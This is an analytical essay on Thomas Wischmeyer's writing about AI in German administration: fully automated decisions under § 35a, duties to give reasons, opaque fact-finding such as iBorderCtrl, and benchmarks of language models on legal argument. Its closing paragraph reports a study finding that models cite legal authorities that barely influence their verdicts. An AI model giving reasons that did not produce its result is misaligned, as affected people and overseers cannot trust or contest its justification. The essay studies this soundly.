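# Thomas Wischmeyer on AI in public administration and its constitutional limits

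## Wischmeyer's work and when German law allows a fully automated decision

Thomas Wischmeyer is a German legal scholar who writes on constitutional law, administrative law and the state's use of information technology. He is a professor at Humboldt University of Berlin and an associate researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute, where he studies how public authorities can use complex digital models and simulations lawfully and productively (*Prof. Dr. Thomas Wischmeyer*). His own list of works, *Schriftenverzeichnis und Vorträge* (2025), includes a 2023 book on information security and the four texts that matter most for AI in government. In the 66-page article *Regulierung intelligenter Systeme* (2018), he argues against an individual right to have machine decisions explained and for procedures that let competent authorities and courts review them. The other three are chapters from 2020: "AI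 and Transparency", on opaque systems; "Regierungs- und Verwaltungshandeln durch KI", on government action by AI (his list announces an expanded edition for 2025); and "Künstliche Intelligenz und neue Begründungsarchitektur", on the duty to give reasons. The last began as a workshop talk in Hamburg in March 2020 and appeared in *Digitale Disruption und Recht*, edited by Eifert (2020).

Before considering questions about reasons or errors, an official who wants to use software has to know whether it may decide a case alone or only help. Under German law, the answer depends on one legal concept, the administrative act.

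### The administrative act and the two conditions of § 35a

An administrative act (Verwaltungsakt) is a binding decision by an authority in an individual case, with legal effect for someone outside the administration. Examples are a tax assessment and the refusal of a building permit. In *Informe nacional de Alemania*, a country report on legal control of algorithmic decisions, Ibler calls the administrative act the administration's most important instrument for individual cases. § 35 of the German federal Administrative Procedure Act (Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz, VwVfG) defines it as, among other things, a ruling.

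In 2016 the federal government took the view that a ruling rests on the will of a person acting for the authority, so the output of a procedure that no official had touched would not be a ruling. Ibler agrees, but other scholars do not. One argument against this view, as Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) point out in *Germany*, is that some permits count as granted once the authority lets a deadline pass, though nobody forms a will in that case either. Parliament settled the matter with a new § 35a, in force since 2017, which brings fully automated decisions under the ordinary rules for administrative acts on two conditions.

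The first condition is that a legal provision permits full automation. The provision can be an act of parliament, an ordinance or a by-law, but an authority cannot decide for itself that one of its procedures is simple enough to automate. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find only a few practical examples, chiefly vehicle registration and the notice demanding the broadcasting fee. Most fields of administrative law have no such provision. Ibler reads the law as allowing software only to prepare decisions in those fields, even where the statute leaves the official no choice about the result.

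The second condition excludes discretion and margins of assessment. Discretion (Ermessen) is the authority's freedom to choose the legal consequence once the statutory conditions are met. For example, an authority that may exempt someone from a ban may also refuse the exemption, limit it to a year, or make it revocable. A margin of assessment (Beurteilungsspielraum) applies earlier, when the authority judges whether a vague statutory condition is met. The textbook case is the grading of a state examination. Courts review both only to a limited extent. This leaves bound decisions, where the statute fixes the outcome once its conditions are met.

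Ibler defends the exclusion on principle. An official with discretion may take account of cost, urgency, public acceptance, even compassion, and he regards this as an act of will, a choice among several lawful results. In his view, a program that applies what it has learned from data makes no such choice, however good its results are. He accepts that a machine may make a discretionary decision when the circumstances leave only one lawful choice, so that discretion has shrunk to zero, an exception that Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer also report.

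An authority that ignores § 35a acts unlawfully, though its decision usually stays in force until someone challenges it. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, scholars treat the missing permission as a procedural error, which a court may disregard if it made no difference to the outcome. The authority cannot correct the error afterwards and would have to open a new procedure. The error is more serious if a machine made a decision that required discretion, because the decision is then also flawed in substance and may be void from the start.

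### Tax, social benefits and the unusual fact

Tax law and social law have their own procedural codes, which set a different condition for full automation. Section 155(4) of the Tax Code (Abgabenordnung) and Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code allow it as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. In taxation, risk management software checks for such reasons. An official handles a return if the software flags an anomaly, if the return is selected in a random check, or if the taxpayer requests it by filling in a special field on the form. The law keeps the software's criteria secret because taxpayers could otherwise avoid being flagged.

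The tax rule is broader than § 35a in that it covers the withdrawal and revocation of tax assessments, which German lawyers had always understood as typical discretionary decisions. Ibler argues that the need for discretion is itself a reason to bring in an official, so only the rest of the decision can be automated.

Standard forms have no room for unusual facts, so when parliament introduced § 35a, it added a sentence to § 24(1) VwVfG. An authority that uses automatic devices must consider a party's factual statements that matter to the individual case and that the automated procedure would miss. Ludwigs and Velling, in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*, describe this as a clarification that the authority's general duty to investigate the facts continues under automation. One practical weakness is that the VwVfG does not specify how a person can ask the authority to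 consider something the online form did not request, whereas tax returns have a special field for this. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer defend the gap, arguing that one strict rule would hardly suit the variety of procedures under the general act.

### Reform plans and other models

Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer still described § 35a with both conditions in 2026, and the wording in Lexmea's online copy of the *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* (VwVfG) matches their account. Political pressure on the provision is growing. The industry association Bitkom praised the federal modernisation agenda, partly for its planned legal basis for fully automated administrative acts. A document published by the Bundestag, the federal parliament, lists better lawmaking among the agenda's fields of action, with the aim of statutes that make automation possible. In June the Bundesregierung (2026), Germany's federal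 government, announced that it wanted to bring a bill developing the VwVfG to cabinet in the last quarter of the year. The announcement links that bill to permits that count as granted after a deadline and to other measures from the agenda, so it is weak evidence for a new § 35a.

Bavaria took a different approach in its 2022 Digital Act, which does not exclude discretionary decisions from full automation. The Act requires regular checks of whether the decision-making algorithms are appropriate, objective and cost-effective, and it obliges authorities to offer advice and hearings with a human being. In Austria, the lower house of parliament voted on 23 September 2026 for a general legal basis for fully automated decisions, and for benefits that people receive without applying, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026).

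### Why Wischmeyer thinks the line is in the wrong place

Wischmeyer objects to § 35a in a few lines of a footnote to his 2020 chapter on reasons. He writes that the statute treats bound decisions as if legal rules had closely structured them in advance, making them easy to automate, and discretionary decisions as if the rules left much open. He argues that the rules can also leave much open in a bound decision or closely structure a discretionary one, and cites the tax and constitutional lawyer Hanno Kube for the point.

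A building permit can be hard to automate even though the authority has no discretion over it. Under § 34(1) of the Federal Building Code, a project in a built-up area has to "fit in" with its immediate surroundings. If it does, and the other requirements are met, the decision is bound: the owner has a right to the permit, and a court can fully review whether the project fits in. Suppose the owner wants four storeys in a street of two-storey houses that already has one taller building at the corner. The authority must judge whether that building sets the standard or is an outlier, and a table of heights cannot settle that. Ibler uses the "fitting in" rule to illustrate a view in the German literature that such decisions are unsuitable for full automation despite the lack of discretion. That view is sensible as policy but hard to defend as an interpretation of § 35a, because the text excludes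 only decisions that involve discretion or a margin of assessment, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that the legislative history gives no support for a wider exclusion.

A hypothetical subsidy for new heating systems illustrates the opposite failure. The statute provides that a ministry *may* grant the subsidy, and an internal guideline fixes the sum at 2,000 euros for every applicant who submits an invoice and proof of residence. The ministry formally has discretion, but the guideline and the principle of equal treatment together leave it none in ordinary cases, so a clerk only checks two documents. Section 35a is still an obstacle to automating the decision. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call guideline-bound discretion a borderline case of permissible automation, and the wording of the section hardly supports going further. The best argument for caution is that an authority with discretion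 has to consider departing from its guideline for an atypical applicant, whom a machine that only matches documents would not identify.

The criticism matters more in practice for trivial discretionary decisions than for difficult bound ones. An authority may automate a difficult bound decision only if a legal provision allows it, so the legislature can simply withhold permission for building permits. § 35a offers no similar relief for the trivial subsidy. To automate it, the ministry would need a special statute that departs from the VwVfG, which is possible because more specific law takes precedence over the VwVfG. The misplaced line therefore does harm mostly by preventing automation. The formula in tax and social law fits Wischmeyer's point better because it depends on the individual case instead of the type of norm, but it also leaves more of the choice to the authority and its software.

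### When assistance becomes decision

In 2020 little of this seemed urgent for AI. The fully automated procedures Wischmeyer knew of, in tax administration and vehicle registration, ran on conventional rule-based software, which applies rules written by people and gives the same output for the same input. Authorities used AI before the decision stage. Police forces used it to predict where crimes would occur, and the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees used it to evaluate records of asylum interviews and passed findings on to the security authorities.

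The division has largely held, although there are now more assisting tools. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer wrote in 2026 that authorities had barely used full automation and still relied mainly on deterministic (rule-based) algorithms for decisions. Among the assisting tools, they found chatbots that answer questions and help with forms, analysis of language samples to determine where refugees come from, and data analysis by the police. The newer tools also include language models. Menhard (2026), in *Das sind Annahmen, die sich schwer belegen lassen*, reported on "Spark Workflow", AI software from the federal digital ministry. The minister, Karsten Wildberger, expects it to speed up administrative procedures considerably, but the digital expert Stefan Kaufmann told Menhard that the ministry had left a number of questions unanswered.

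Wischmeyer argues that administrative law has to deal with AI even when it only assists officials. He rejects the view of Ulrich Stelkens, who wrote in a standard commentary on the VwVfG in 2018 that AI was not yet an issue for administrative law. Wischmeyer borrows a scale from the Data Ethics Commission, which advised the federal government. At one end, a person decides with the help of calculated information. In the middle, the calculation narrows what the person can realistically decide, and at the far end it settles the matter. Wischmeyer holds that decisions move along this scale toward full automation because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, and default effects, the tendency to leave a preset option as it is. An official with sixty files and a screen that already proposes "refuse" formally decides every case, but may in practice only confirm the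 proposal. An official who does pause over a proposal still has to justify a result that includes a contribution she cannot understand.

Wischmeyer cites the Commission and the legal scholar Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem for the claim that officials come to defer to software. He offers no measurements of how often German officials do this, so his chapter does not establish how large the effect is in a given office. His legal point requires only that some officials defer some of the time, because software then also influences decisions that are not "fully" automated under § 35a.

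European law has since moved in the same direction. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. One of its exceptions is for national laws that contain suitable safeguards, and the legal provision that § 35a requires is meant to ensure that automated procedures meet this standard. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case about Schufa, a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if it largely determines whether a bank refuses credit, even though the bank takes the final step. It thereby rejected a literal reading of Article 22, under which a human signature at the end would take a decision outside the article.

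The ruling did not concern a public authority, so applying it to one is an inference. But the structure is the same if an office routinely follows a risk score. The resulting act would fall outside § 35a because an official issued it, while the score behind it would fall under Article 22 and need a justification there. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer welcome the Court's intention but report a criticism of its method. It is fairly easy to establish whether a human took part, but harder to establish whether the human was decisively influenced, and the person seeking protection may find this difficult to show. Wischmeyer's sliding scale has the same difficulty, because he does not say at what point assistance becomes too much.

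### The constitution and machines that learn

Ibler concludes that the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, does not generally rule out automated decisions in individual cases, and cites Wischmeyer's 2024 commentary on Article 91c in support. Wischmeyer also wrote a commentary in 2018 on this article, which is the one closest to the subject. Parliament added the article in 2009 so that the federation and the states could cooperate on information technology, and in 2017 extended it to a nationwide network of online portals for public services.

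Article 91c supports little more than that modest conclusion, because it distributes powers over networks and portals. How far a machine may decide about a person depends instead on human dignity, the bans on discrimination, the principles of democracy and the rule of law, and the guarantee of effective judicial protection in Article 19(4). Ibler infers from Article 19(4) that courts must be able to examine the algorithm as well as the result. He also claims that the constitution reserves burdensome discretionary decisions for humans, with AI at most in a supporting role. If he is right, parliament could not fix § 35a simply by deleting the exclusion of discretion, and Bavaria's more permissive rule would have to be read narrowly.

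Lawyers also disagree about whether Section 35a covers systems that learn from data, since it refers only to "automatic devices" and leaves the question open. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer connect the provision with deterministic algorithms, whose steps an authority can trace and whose results it can predict, and with the standardised decisions that suit such algorithms. Wischmeyer likewise thinks that the drafters had simple if-then decisions in mind. He nevertheless discusses the use of opaque AI in a decision under § 35a as a real possibility, and sees the duty to give reasons as the problem. Ibler remarks that the provision's opening words seem to cover even self-learning systems, but relies on the two conditions and the constitution to limit their use.

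The wording favours the broader reading, since a learning system that issues a notice without human involvement is an automatic device in the ordinary sense. The history of the provision supports the narrower one. Schleswig-Holstein addressed the question explicitly in its 2022 act on the use of information technology, which distinguishes assistance, delegated decisions and autonomous decisions, and allows for machine learning in the last category. Other legislatures that permit full automation in a field would do well to specify which kind of system they mean, because a permission written with a registration form in mind could otherwise cover software whose individual results even its operator cannot explain.

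## Giving reasons for facts that an opaque system has found

Even where a statute clearly permits such software, the authority has to explain the result. Under § 39 VwVfG, a written or electronic administrative act must state the essential factual and legal reasons for the decision. If an office refuses a permit because a building has no second escape route, its letter must mention the missing route (the factual reason) and the rule that requires one (the legal reason). Wischmeyer observes that debates about automation often mix up the two, although they raise quite different problems. He thinks the administration can accept an opaque system for finding facts, within limits.

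An exception in the second paragraph of § 39 frees authorities from giving reasons for acts that they issue in large numbers or with automatic devices, unless the individual case calls for them. Wischmeyer reports that lawyers widely regard this exception as dead law. He leaves open whether parliament could update it for non-critical decisions made with AI.

### What the reasons are for

In his chapter in the volume edited by Eifert, Wischmeyer argues that the duty to give reasons has three constitutional functions. First, it makes the administration decide rationally, which for him means finding the right answer by weighing reasons against counter-reasons. Second, it ties the authority to democratic statute. Statutory language is open, so officials have to fill it in when they apply it, and having to write down their reasons reminds them to do so by the accepted methods of legal argument.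 Third, it lets the person who receives the decision judge whether a challenge has any prospect of success, which also prepares for review by a court. The EU Court of Justice similarly expects EU institutions to give reasoning that is clear enough for the people affected to understand and for the Court to review.

Suppose an office tells a student that it turned down her grant because her parents earned 71,000 euros. She can compare the figure with their tax assessment and object if it is wrong. If the office told her only that a program had rated her need as low, she would have no figure to check.

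### Making a decision and presenting it

German lawyers distinguish between making a decision (Herstellung) and presenting it (Darstellung). Making covers everything that produced the result, including the official's mood and a colleague's remark in the corridor. Presenting means justifying the result to others under the law. The distinction became popular during the first debate about automating the administration, which Wischmeyer thinks was no coincidence. He cites a 1966 book by the sociologist Niklas Luhmann.

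A statement of reasons belongs to the presentation of a decision. According to Wischmeyer, people often overlook this and expect a kind of scientific explanation that lists every cause. In practice, officials leave out a good deal, including any hidden motives. They only have to explain why the authority considers the conditions of the legal rule met. On the prevailing reading, an authority satisfies § 39 even if its reasons are objectively wrong, as long as it actually acted on them.

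Officials don't have to describe what went on in their heads when they give reasons, so the opacity of software is not a problem at this point. It becomes one when the software supplies the fact on which the decision is based.

Wischmeyer's example is iBorderCtrl, a system that authorities in several member states tested for use on travellers from outside the EU. An avatar asked travellers questions and filmed their answers, and AI software searched their facial expressions and statements for patterns typical of deception. Wischmeyer doubted that such patterns, if they are stable at all, hold across cultures. Nobody planned to let the system turn people away by itself. The European Commission funded it as a research project from 2016 to 2019, and it did not enter regular border checks. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued for the project's documents in March 2019 and won access to only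 some of them. The EU Court of Justice dismissed his appeal in 2023.

Wischmeyer imagines a statute that allows border officers to refuse entry to someone who has tried to deceive them. Deception is then a statutory condition, so an officer who refuses entry has to explain why she thinks it is met. If she relied on the system, she can honestly say only that it flagged the traveller. If nobody can tell which features of the face or the answers led to the flag, she can give no further reasons, and the gap in the technical explanation leaves a gap in the legal justification.

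As Wischmeyer described the technology in 2020, only the individual calculation is opaque, so the gap is narrower than the phrase "black box" suggests. Specialists understand the methods and architecture because they design and audit them. They can also measure a system's performance precisely, which is usually why an authority wants it. But they may be unable to locate the error even when a result is obviously wrong. The authority can therefore tell the traveller a lot about how the system generally behaves but very little about why it flagged her.

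### The comparison with a human official

This seems insufficient, because reasons concern the individual case. Wischmeyer finds support for that view in the constitutional right to be heard in court and in Article 22 GDPR. Defenders of AI reply that nobody could fully reconstruct individual decisions before AI either. An official may have a hidden agenda, be lazy or be inclined to discriminate, and none of this appears in the file.

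Wischmeyer accepts the reply only in part. An affected person can question an official about the case and ask her to clarify. People also have to assume that they can in principle understand one another's reasoning, because no human community could exist without that assumption. He saw no basis for assuming the same about AI, at least at the time.

He then argues that in practice the difference is one of degree. A border officer who believes that a traveller is lying can put only a small part of her impression into words, and rules on keeping and inspecting files would not help much. She might also lie about her reasons, which Wischmeyer regards as the human equivalent of the machine's foreign logic. If she is biased, people usually find out only by examining many of her cases, which is also how they detect bias in software. He makes a similar point about officers who use breathalysers, who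 can rarely explain how the devices work and rely on others to have tested them.

He concludes from this that traceability in the individual case has long been a regulative idea, an aim that practice never fully reaches. He does not dismiss it as an illusion, because it shows the direction in which practice should develop. He wants it to apply to technical systems as well, so that their makers keep them as traceable as possible.

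This is a good answer to anyone who demands more complete reasons from software than officials have ever given. It is less convincing for the person who has to decide whether to contest a decision. An officer who tells a traveller that the hotel he named closed last year may have revealed only a small part of her motives, but he can reply that the hotel has reopened. If a system flags him without giving a reason, he has nothing to reply to. Human reasons can be very incomplete and still be open to challenge, so even a difference of degree in how much is explained can matter a great deal. Officers can also lie about their reasons, but that does not quite put them on a par with the software, because an officer who lies breaks a duty and may be held accountable.

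### A speed camera that kept no data

Eight months before Wischmeyer's talk, a German constitutional court treated traceability as a strict requirement in a case about a 100-euro fine. On 17 June 2016, a laser device in the Saarland town of Friedrichsthal had recorded a driver at 27 km/h over the limit. His lawyer asked for the raw measurement data, the individual readings from which the device calculates a speed, but this model, Jenoptik's Traffistar S 350, did not store them. The driver's expert reported that the remaining data were far from sufficient for an independent check.

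The local court in Saarbrücken refused to hear expert evidence on the point, and the higher regional court refused leave to appeal. Both followed established case law, under which a court may rely on a "standardised measurement procedure" unless the driver points to concrete signs of an error. The driver objected that he could not find any such signs without the data.

In *Lv 7/17* (2019), Saarland's constitutional court (Verfassungsgerichtshof des Saarlandes) heard three experts. One was Alexander Ratschko of the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), the national metrology institute that had certified the device. He reported that 21,121 test measurements had confirmed that the device stayed within the permitted error. He saw no benefit in storing raw data, because in his view only the institute's reference sites could establish whether a measurement was correct.

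The other two experts, the engineer Johannes Priester and Andreas Schütze, professor of measurement technology at Saarland University, disagreed. Conditions on the road may differ from any the institute tested, and the raw data would show, for example, whether the device had discarded an unusual number of readings. Even without knowing the manufacturer's secret algorithm, an expert could use data from several measurements to build a model and check whether a particular result was plausible. A later inspection of the device could not replace this check, because nobody can recreate that day's traffic and weather.

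On 5 July 2019 the court set aside both decisions because they violated the driver's rights to a fair trial and an effective defence. The judges did not doubt that the institute had worked carefully, but they held that a test done years earlier cannot rule out every later error, and that the state may not simply assure citizens that everything is in order. If a technical process produces incriminating findings about people, those people must in principle be able to follow the process and have it checked independently of the state. This requirement applies in every case, however small the burden. The judges compared the device with a laboratory, which nobody would allow to destroy a blood sample straight after the analysis on the ground that such analyses are nearly always right.

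### Voting machines and flat rates

The Verfassungsgerichtshof des Saarlandes relied heavily on the Federal Constitutional Court's 2009 voting-machine ruling. That ruling allowed electronic voting machines only if citizens could check the result afterwards, even though the PTB had tested the machines and the interior ministry had approved them. The Saarland court conceded that the ruling rested mainly on the principle that elections are public, but found a second basis for it in the rule of law, which requires that people can see and control every exercise of state power.

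Wischmeyer calls the voting-machine ruling far-sighted, given what has since emerged about the security of government IT. But he disputes that it yields a standard for the whole administration, because voting is an exceptionally sensitive act. He also finds the Saarland court's own reasoning thin and accuses it of hastily turning a regulative idea into a rule.

He prefers to compare AI with mass administration, where the law lets authorities generalise. A tax office that applies a flat-rate deduction for work expenses, for example, does not ask what each employee spent. Strictly speaking, such generalisation concerns the duty to investigate the facts under § 24 VwVfG, not the duty to give reasons. But AI and mass administration both raise the question of how far the affected person must put up with an assumption she cannot refute and with treatment as a member of a group. Under German law,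 the legislature has to authorise the generalisation, and it has less room to do so where fundamental rights are especially at stake. Roughly speaking, social law tolerates more generalisation than criminal law.

Wischmeyer wants the same approach for software. The legislature should decide, depending on the context, whether testing the system's general reliability is enough or whether the authority must be able to trace a result in every detail. He admits that clear standards for this choice do not exist yet and leaves it to courts and scholars to develop them.

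The analogy with flat rates is weak in one respect. Parliament chooses a flat rate and writes it into the law, where anyone can read and criticise it. A learning system derives its generalisations from data, so a parliament that approves the system approves patterns it has never seen. The analogy also supports the outcome in Saarland, if not the reasoning, because a speeding fine is a penalty and, on Wischmeyer's scale, penalties leave little room for generalisation.

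In a footnote, Wischmeyer acknowledges that the problem in Saarland was missing data and not an intelligent algorithm, but he sees no essential difference for his purposes. The difference does matter, because the judges demanded an independent check of the result, which experts could carry out without access to the algorithm. The judges stressed that the device could easily have stored the data and that the data would have made a check possible. They added that the missing data would not have restricted the defence if they had been useless for checking. An opaque system could therefore pass the judges' test if someone can verify its output in another way. This is possible for speed but hardly for lying, because a recording of the interview contains no reading from which an expert could calculate whether the traveller told the truth.

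The judgment is harder to reconcile with Wischmeyer's position on oversight. He relies on expert supervisory authorities to make up for what the individual cannot see, but the judges wanted a check that the state did not control. They did not consider the thorough work of a specialised public institute sufficient.

### The dispute after 2019

The judgment binds only the courts of Saarland, and constitutional courts elsewhere have been more reserved. On 20 June 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court declined to accept a complaint about unsaved measurement data (2 BvR 1167/20) because the complainant had not adequately shown that the right to a fair trial obliges the state to keep or create potential evidence for the defence. That November, the constitutional court of North Rhine-Westphalia cited this decision in rejecting a driver's application for an interim order (VerfGH NRW 2023). She had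 not shown such a duty either. In March 2025, the same court rejected as inadmissible a complaint about an 80-euro fine based on a measurement by the same type of device as in the Saarland case (VerfGH NRW 2025).

All of these complaints failed on admissibility. The judges put the burden of argument on the driver and did not rule out that the state has such a duty. The outcome fits Wischmeyer's opposition to a general rule of traceability, but it does not show that the courts share his reasons. Wischmeyer's *Schriftenverzeichnis und Vorträge* (2025) lists two notes on the dispute, a 2020 case note with Oskar Schumacher on a decision of the higher regional court in Hamm about unsaved data, and a 2024 note on the federal decision in *Juristische Schulung*, a journal for law students.

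### Weighing each system

Wischmeyer's alternative to a ban is to examine each system and weigh three things:

- how far the lack of an explanation harms the legal position of individuals, including through side effects that nobody intended
- how far the system serves the interests of individuals and the public
- how far other controls, such as disclosure duties and expert supervision, compensate for the missing traceability and keep the system in check

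Wischmeyer explains the side effects with the concept of "intellectual debt", which he takes from the American legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain. A society that uses many systems without knowing why they work cannot foresee how they will affect one another. To assess the benefits, Wischmeyer asks what the administration would lose if it insisted on traceability everywhere. He could do without intelligent video surveillance, but he thinks that giving up AI altogether and leaving it to the private sector would be a surrender rather than a responsible way to handle its risks.

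An invented example shows how much the compensating controls can do. Suppose 10,000 travellers pass through a system like iBorderCtrl and 100 of them lie. The system flags 90 of the liars and 990 of the 9,900 truthful travellers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Truthful | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

The system correctly classifies 90% of the liars and 90% of the truthful travellers. An auditor could confirm both figures and certify it as 90% reliable. Yet only 90 of the 1,080 people flagged, or about 8%, lied. A letter refusing entry because "a system with a tested reliability of 90% detected deception" would be literally accurate, but eleven truthful people would receive it for every liar.

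The flag is some evidence of lying, since it raises the probability that a given traveller is lying from 1% to about 8%. How strong that evidence is depends on how many travellers lie. If 2,000 of the 10,000 lied, the same system would flag 1,800 liars and 800 truthful people, and 69% of the flags would be right. Testing the device alone cannot show how many travellers lie, and the number may differ between border crossings. Better technology would help, but with 100 liars, the system would have to flag fewer than 1% of truthful travellers for a flag to be more likely right than wrong.

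A human officer with the same error rates would also be wrong about eleven in twelve of the people she suspected, and Wischmeyer could fairly point out that nobody measures how often she is wrong. But she would have to name something specific about the traveller that made her suspect him, and he could dispute it.

Under the balancing test, a refusal of entry based on the flag alone should fail. The harm is serious, and refusing everyone flagged would turn away 990 truthful people to catch 90 liars. Closer supervision would measure the error rate more exactly, but it would not show which travellers had lied. Using the flag to choose whom to question further is easier to defend, provided that the officer does not treat it as proof of a lie, because the harm is then mostly a delay. If she refuses entry after the interview because a traveller's account contradicts his documents, she can state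 the contradiction in her letter, and he can contest it without knowing anything about the system.

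## Giving legal reasons, and which decisions a machine may justify

The officer at the border also has to decide what the law means by deception. Suppose a traveller told her that he had booked a hotel for a week, when he had booked four nights. What he said and whether it was true are questions of fact, but whether a careless answer about something minor counts as an attempt to deceive is a question of law that no measurement can settle. She has to interpret the statute and defend her interpretation. Wischmeyer treats the legal side of the statement of reasons separately because software would have to argue for an interpretation there, while software that finds facts only has to get them right.

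In 2020 Wischmeyer thought the question mainly concerned full automation, because in other procedures an official would usually write the legal argument herself. Language models have changed that, since drafting text is their most obvious use in an office. An official may now receive a finished legal argument and simply sign it.

### A tenable justification

In his chapter in Eifert's volume, Wischmeyer argues that whether a justification satisfies § 39 VwVfG doesn't depend on the moral status of whoever or whatever supplied the text. The authority has to go through the relevant conditions of the legal rule and the main questions of interpretation, using the recognised methods of legal argument. Its justification has to be tenable, which means that it meets those methodological standards, even if another lawyer would have decided differently. Wischmeyer therefore sets aside the debate about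 whether machines can give reasons. Philosophers have traditionally regarded that ability as the mark of an autonomous subject, and most people deny that machines have it.

Wischmeyer sees no reason in principle why a machine could not meet this standard. Older rule-based programs could only insert passages written in advance. A trained system can find arguments in earlier decisions, classify them and order them by probability, so it can reuse a reason that worked before in a case that looks similar. Wischmeyer compares it to a weak caseworker who has not understood the law but reads decisions in similar cases and copies passages from them, often enough the right ones. This is hardly ideal, but it happens, and he would not say that the caseworker's letter lacks reasons as long as the argument basically holds up.

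Wischmeyer does set a lower limit. Following a warning from the legal philosopher Alf Ross, he says that reasons must not become a façade. He also quotes Hoffmann-Riem's criticism of legal scholarship that considers almost anything justifiable and mainly expects lawyers to be good at building façades. The poor caseworker is close to that limit. If he had decided to refuse first and then looked for passages to support the refusal, his letter might read exactly like one from a colleague whom the same passages had persuaded.

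### Open texture and the trivial case

Wischmeyer located the main difficulty in the law rather than in the machines. He noted that software in 2020 could already sometimes analyse standard contract clauses faster and more accurately than lawyers, at least under laboratory conditions. But legal argument is something of a black box too. Many legal terms have an open texture, meaning that their wording does not settle every case people will apply them to. An official who justifies a decision under such a term has to make further decisions as she writes, so she cannot separate making the decision from presenting it. She also has to find the applicable rule and fit it to the facts, and lawyers disagree about how much context she should consider.

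Parliament could try to avoid the difficulty by passing only rules that a computer can process. Wischmeyer rejects this as a general programme. In his view, openness is a central feature of democratic law that officials must reduce in individual cases but that nobody should try to eliminate altogether. He says little in defence of this view, but it is easy to support. A parliament can agree to protect people from "undue hardship" without agreeing on a list of hardships, and the phrase also covers hardships that nobody foresaw.

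He therefore distinguished trivial cases from complex ones. In trivial cases, chiefly the simple if-then decisions of mass administration, he thought machine-written reasons could do everything the law expects of legal reasons. Administrative law also has "stop rules" that limit how much argument an authority owes. Complex cases touch on conflicts that divide society, and they demand more argument. He thought these cases were too much for the technology, though he cautiously added "still" in brackets. He wrote that its abilities ended almost exactly where legal method in the proper sense began.

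A single procedure can raise both trivial and complex questions, and the line between them does not match the statutory line between bound and discretionary decisions, which Wischmeyer criticises anyway. Someone who meets the conditions of § 10 of the Nationality Act has a right to German citizenship. One condition is five years of lawful residence, which a program can count. Another is a commitment to the free democratic basic order. If the applicant shared an extremist group's post eight years ago and later deleted it, somebody has to argue what that commitment requires. Even rules full of numbers can be demanding. *SteuerLLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for German tax law, describes a field where a correct answer needs exact citations, interpretation of interlocking rules, written argument and accurate arithmetic.

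A nearly forgotten exception in § 39(2) no. 3 can exempt automated acts from the duty to give reasons. Wischmeyer takes no position on reviving it, but he argues that the law adjusts this duty to how much legitimacy a body already has and how much the particular decision needs. Parliament owes no reasons for its statutes. An authority may omit them where the decision seems trivial, and the Federal Constitutional Court may reject a complaint without them because it would otherwise have too many cases to handle. On that logic, a revived exception could cover a fee that anyone can look up in a table, but hardly the citizenship case, because using software gives an authority no additional legitimacy.

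### How well language models now argue German law

German law students learn to write a legal opinion (Gutachten) in which they name a rule, define its terms, apply them to the facts and reach a conclusion. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) gave such exercises to 12 AI systems. The three best passed 76% to 83% of 581 published cases and 93% to 100% of 15 cases written for the study. People, mostly law students, also worked on the new cases, with a two-hour limit. They passed 52% of the time when they could search legal databases and the internet but not use AI, and 88% of the time when they could use AI.

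A language model graded the solutions, and the researchers compared its marks with those of human graders on 45 of them. The correlation was 0.76 for solutions written by people but only 0.64 for those written by machines, so the exact pass rates are uncertain. Human marks are also an unreliable standard, since the graders' highest and lowest marks for the same solution differed by an average of 24 points out of 100.

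Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBam*, tested 32 models on 81 cases in public law, which includes administrative law. The cases came from an exam course at the University of Passau. The models scored between 4.81 and 76.42, where the course's own solutions score 100. The facts of a case cite about four provisions and the solution about 52, so a model has to find most of the law itself. The course has never published its cases, and the researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the solutions. The longest run of words that a model's essay shared with the solution to its case was typically seven, compared with five for solutions to other cases.

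Access to legal texts helped the models only slightly, although Wischmeyer had assumed that a system would need well-prepared databases to argue competently. When Zubaer and colleagues gave seven models the full text of the provisions cited in the solution, scores rose by two to six points. Ordinary automated search added at most 4.1 points, and three of the seven models did not improve significantly. The weaker models evidently lacked something other than the text of the law.

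These results show that Wischmeyer's claim that the technology is at best good enough for trivial cases is out of date. The best models no longer do poor casework by the standard that German law schools apply to their students. But an exam, unlike administrative work, supplies complete and undisputed facts. A grader may also reward either side of a well-argued controversy, whereas an authority has to choose one side and enforce it.

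The typical mistakes also matter because they are hard to notice. The strongest systems in the study by Nagl and colleagues sometimes wrote more than 2,000 words and still earned at most half the marks for applying the rule to the facts. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, more often built a well-formed argument on the wrong rule. An authority that wants to keep its files on its own servers would probably choose an open-weight model.

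A second model could check the first, but only to a limited extent. *GradeLegal* (2026) compares the marks 27 models gave with those experts gave. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the best result was 0.91 in public law and 0.60 in criminal law. The models reached the higher figure when given a sample solution and a grading rubric, but an authority deciding a new case has no sample solution.

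### Whether the stated reasons produced the result

A good argument may have had little influence on the result it supports. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes a direct test of this on seven open-weight models. The researchers left the facts of a case unchanged, replaced the legal authority the model had named with an unrelated one, and read the model's developing verdict from its internal states. When the models had to name the governing authority, they named the right one in 66.7% to 100% of answers. Replacing the authority changed the verdict much less reliably: in at most 21.7% of cases on a test of American case law, in 30% to 76.7% on cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, and in 43.3% to 50% on contracts. The effect was no more reliable in larger models.

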